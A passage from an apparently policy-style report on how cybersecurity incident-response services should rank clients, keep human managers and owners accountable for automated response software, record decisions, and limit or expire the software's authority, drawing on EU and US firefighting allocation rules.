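Public bodies that allocate scarce crews publish their priorities. The National Multi-Agency Coordinating Group (2026), which allocates firefighters between American regions, puts human life first, then considers communities and their infrastructure, the ability to attack new fires, and cost. The European Union's Cyber Solidarity Act lists criteria for choosing between simultaneous requests to the EU reserve, including the severity of the incident, the type of organisation affected, the risk of spread to other countries and what the applicant has already done.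 If two requests still rank equally, a member state's request comes before one from an EU institution or a partner country outside the EU.

Anyone can dispute published criteria, even when the result is unwelcome. The EU's criteria for its cybersecurity reserve put "essential" organisations first, but they do not determine whether a hospital or a bank gets help first if both are essential. Within member states, the reserve serves only organisations in sectors that EU law counts as critical, which excludes many charities.

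For a service with many clients, a named person in the role Ghanem calls the accountable owner should set the aim in writing before any incident. Clients should advise but probably not vote, since each would have reason to vote for itself. Among the American firefighters, representatives of nine regions similarly advise four voting members.

During an incident, the service may have to change the ranking quickly. Microsoft's system trains once a day and ignores any signal it hasn't seen before until a later round of training. This keeps unfamiliar data from pushing an incident to the top, but a detection rule written in the morning for a zero-day might add nothing to an incident's score until the next day. Somebody on duty needs the authority to add such a signal by hand.

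A duty manager should be able to add new evidence at once, such as by raising F's score after learning that F's server has contacted the attacker. Only the owner should be able to change the aim, such as by counting harm at hospitals triple, and the owner should give a reason and tell every client. Otherwise the client that complains loudest during the emergency could change the priorities. The owner must be reachable for this to work. The American group, for example, meets at least once every weekday when fires are at their worst.

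### When nobody answers

Sophos asks customers of its response service to choose in advance how much authority its staff will have, and *MDR threat response* describes three modes. Under "Authorize", staff contain an attack and then inform the customer. Under "Collaborate", they investigate but need written permission to act. Under "Notify Only", they only report what they see. Customers who choose "Collaborate" can tick a box that lets Sophos act if none of their contacts answers the phone. Otherwise, the response to an overnight attack may wait until morning.

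The American firefighting group also treats silence as consent. When it votes by text message on committing crews, staff try to reach any agency that has not replied and count it as approving if they cannot. With four voting agencies, a missing reply usually leaves three others that have considered the request. If a single duty manager had to approve the software's proposals, the same rule would let the software decide alone whenever the manager did not reply. The service should then treat the action as automatic from the start and limit it accordingly.

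The right default when nobody answers depends on the action. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) lists three things a system can do while the responsible person is away: continue safely, reduce its service, or wait in a controlled state. If a request to isolate an office laptop goes unanswered, the system can isolate it anyway, because a mistake would do little harm. Software might block a hospital pharmacy server's Internet traffic but keep the server's links to the wards. A crew could leave for the highest-ranked client after 15 minutes without an answer.

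Response software sometimes cannot determine whether its own action took effect. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang et al., 2026) describes a laboratory system, built for schools and universities, that restarts safely after a crash. If the system was about to block an address when it crashed, it checks whether the block is in place. If it cannot tell, it does not try again, because a second attempt could create a duplicate rule. It puts the case on hold for a person instead, which helps only if somebody is on duty.

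### What the decider sees and how many requests arrive

A score of 0.3 can mean that a client's sensors found little, or that the client has few sensors. The person who assigns crews needs to know which, so the service should show beside each score how many of the client's machines send telemetry, when anyone last checked the client in person, and what would stop working if the attack succeeded. If only two of client F's ten servers report anything, its score of 0.2 is a weak reason to leave it until last.

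Microsoft's system lists the signals that contributed most to each score. All 17 customers who answered a survey said this helped them understand the ranking. But the list can include only signals the system received, so it doesn't warn customers about missing ones. In 354,403 sessions, customers re-sorted the queue only 2.6% of the time. They may have agreed with the ranking or simply left the default in place.

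Applicants can supply some of the information the software lacks. A request to the EU reserve must describe the likely impact, the help needed, the steps already taken and any other support available. A shorter version of this form would let a clinic with no sensors report that its appointment system is down. It would also show that a bank has already hired its own response team. A receptionist should be able to complete the form by phone, or it will favour applicants with security staff.

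A manager who receives too many requests cannot oversee them properly, as the manager with 120 approvals showed. Ghanem would not count review by an operator without enough time as oversight, and would move such decisions to L3, where software acts within limits and people check a sample. Ghanem predicts that at high volumes this catches more mistakes than approving each action, but nobody has yet tested the prediction directly. Until someone does, a service can at least cap the queue. If a manager can check 12 requests properly in an hour, the 13th should follow the agreed default or go to a second manager.

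The EU filters out trivial requests before they reach the reserve's crews. Each member state sends its requests through one national contact point, and applicants must first take "all appropriate measures" themselves. A private service that copied the second rule would need to adjust it to each client's means, since a clinic may only be able to switch off its server.

### Overruling, recording and ending authority

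A duty manager should be able to overrule the software, and the accountable owner should be able to overrule the manager. A client should be able to refuse an action on its own machines, because it knows best what depends on them, but it should not be able to keep a crew that the service needs elsewhere. The American firefighting group likewise puts national needs above the claims of the agency that owns a crew.

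The record of each decision should include what the software recommended, what the person chose and why, and which clients went without help as a result. Services may be tempted to leave out the last item, but an auditor needs it to see whether the same clients repeatedly go without help. Dissent is also worth recording, because a member of the firefighting group can then consent to a decision while noting unresolved concerns. This avoids a deadlock and keeps the concerns on record in case the decision turns out badly.

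Huynh and colleagues record a manager's approval separately from what the software did, because an approved block can still fail. Separate records for crews would likewise show whether a client waited because a manager refused to send a crew or because the crew's van broke down.

Clients who lost out also need a way to object. *When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes giving every action an identifier that an affected person can cite without access to the organisation's internal systems. This might help a subscriber behind a blocked shared address or a charity that never received its response crew. An objection will rarely change anything during the attack, but it can lead to a correction before the next one. The EU requires users of its reserve to report within two months on the help they received, but it does not ask for reports from those it turned down.

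Emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency unless somebody sets an end date. American fire crews normally work 14-day assignments. Managers can extend an assignment by up to 14 more days, but only for listed reasons, such as an imminent threat to life and property or a lack of replacements. A security service could similarly give software wider powers for 12 hours at a time and require the owner to renew them.

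The software's authority should also end when its basis changes. Ghanem wants organisations to repeat their tests of independence whenever they update a model. Badlani and Bansal say teams must keep their list of reversible actions up to date, but set no date on which earned authority lapses. A yearly review would be too slow for a product that changes every few weeks, so the software could return to shadow mode after each major update for the actions that the update affects.

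When the software's authority to act expires, its earlier actions don't have to be reversed. A time limit makes sense for a block on an address, which may be reassigned to someone else, but not for the isolation of a machine that an intruder may still control. The service should set one time for the software to stop taking new actions and another for a person to review each machine that is still offline.

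### Prior approval, recall and rules agreed beforehand

A service can require a manager to approve each dispatch, send crews at once and let the manager recall them, or skip case-by-case review and follow a rule everyone agreed to beforehand. Suppose ten of every 100 dispatches would go to the wrong client. A review takes 30 minutes, and a crew that stays at the wrong client wastes eight hours.

If a manager must approve each dispatch first, all 100 crews wait 30 minutes, losing 50 crew-hours in total. If the manager can recall crews after dispatch instead, the 90 correctly sent crews lose no time. Each of the ten wrongly sent crews travels for up to 30 minutes before the manager recalls it and takes as long to return, so together they lose at most ten crew-hours. With no review, those ten crews waste eight hours each, or 80 crew-hours in total.

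These figures assume that the manager notices every mistake, which the experiments on human review make unlikely. If the manager notices only half, five crews waste eight hours each whichever kind of review the service uses:

| Arrangement | Delay before a correct dispatch | Crew-hours lost if the manager catches every mistake | Crew-hours lost if the manager catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | 30 minutes | 50 | 90 |
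| Immediate dispatch with recall | None | 10 | 45 |
| Agreed rule, no review | None | 80 | 80 |

Prior approval saves more time than it takes only if the reviewer is good. If the manager misses half the mistakes, approval loses more time than having no review. Recall loses less time than approval in both cases. On these assumptions, it would do so as long as fewer than half of the dispatches were wrong, because a recalled crew never loses more than twice the time the review takes.

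The comparison leaves out some drawbacks of recall. A crew that has started work may leave machines half repaired, and a manager may find it harder to take help away from a client than to withhold it. Clients should therefore know that a crew can be recalled until a stated point, such as the start of repairs. The calculation also assumes that a manager reviews every dispatch promptly. If nobody does, crews are sent immediately under an agreed rule, without review.

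An agreed rule applies the same way at 2 a.m. as at noon, and clients can argue about it before anyone needs a crew. But errors in it are harder to contain, because a rule that undervalues clinics will do so at every dispatch until somebody changes it. A service could try a new rule on a few dispatches first, as vendors do with staged releases, and combine it with a right of recall.

Crew-hours are the wrong measure when a mistake does immediate harm. A manager can turn a van around before it arrives, but software that isolates a pharmacy server stops the pharmacy's work at once. In such cases, the service should weigh the harm of waiting against the harm of a mistake, as with Defender's containment.
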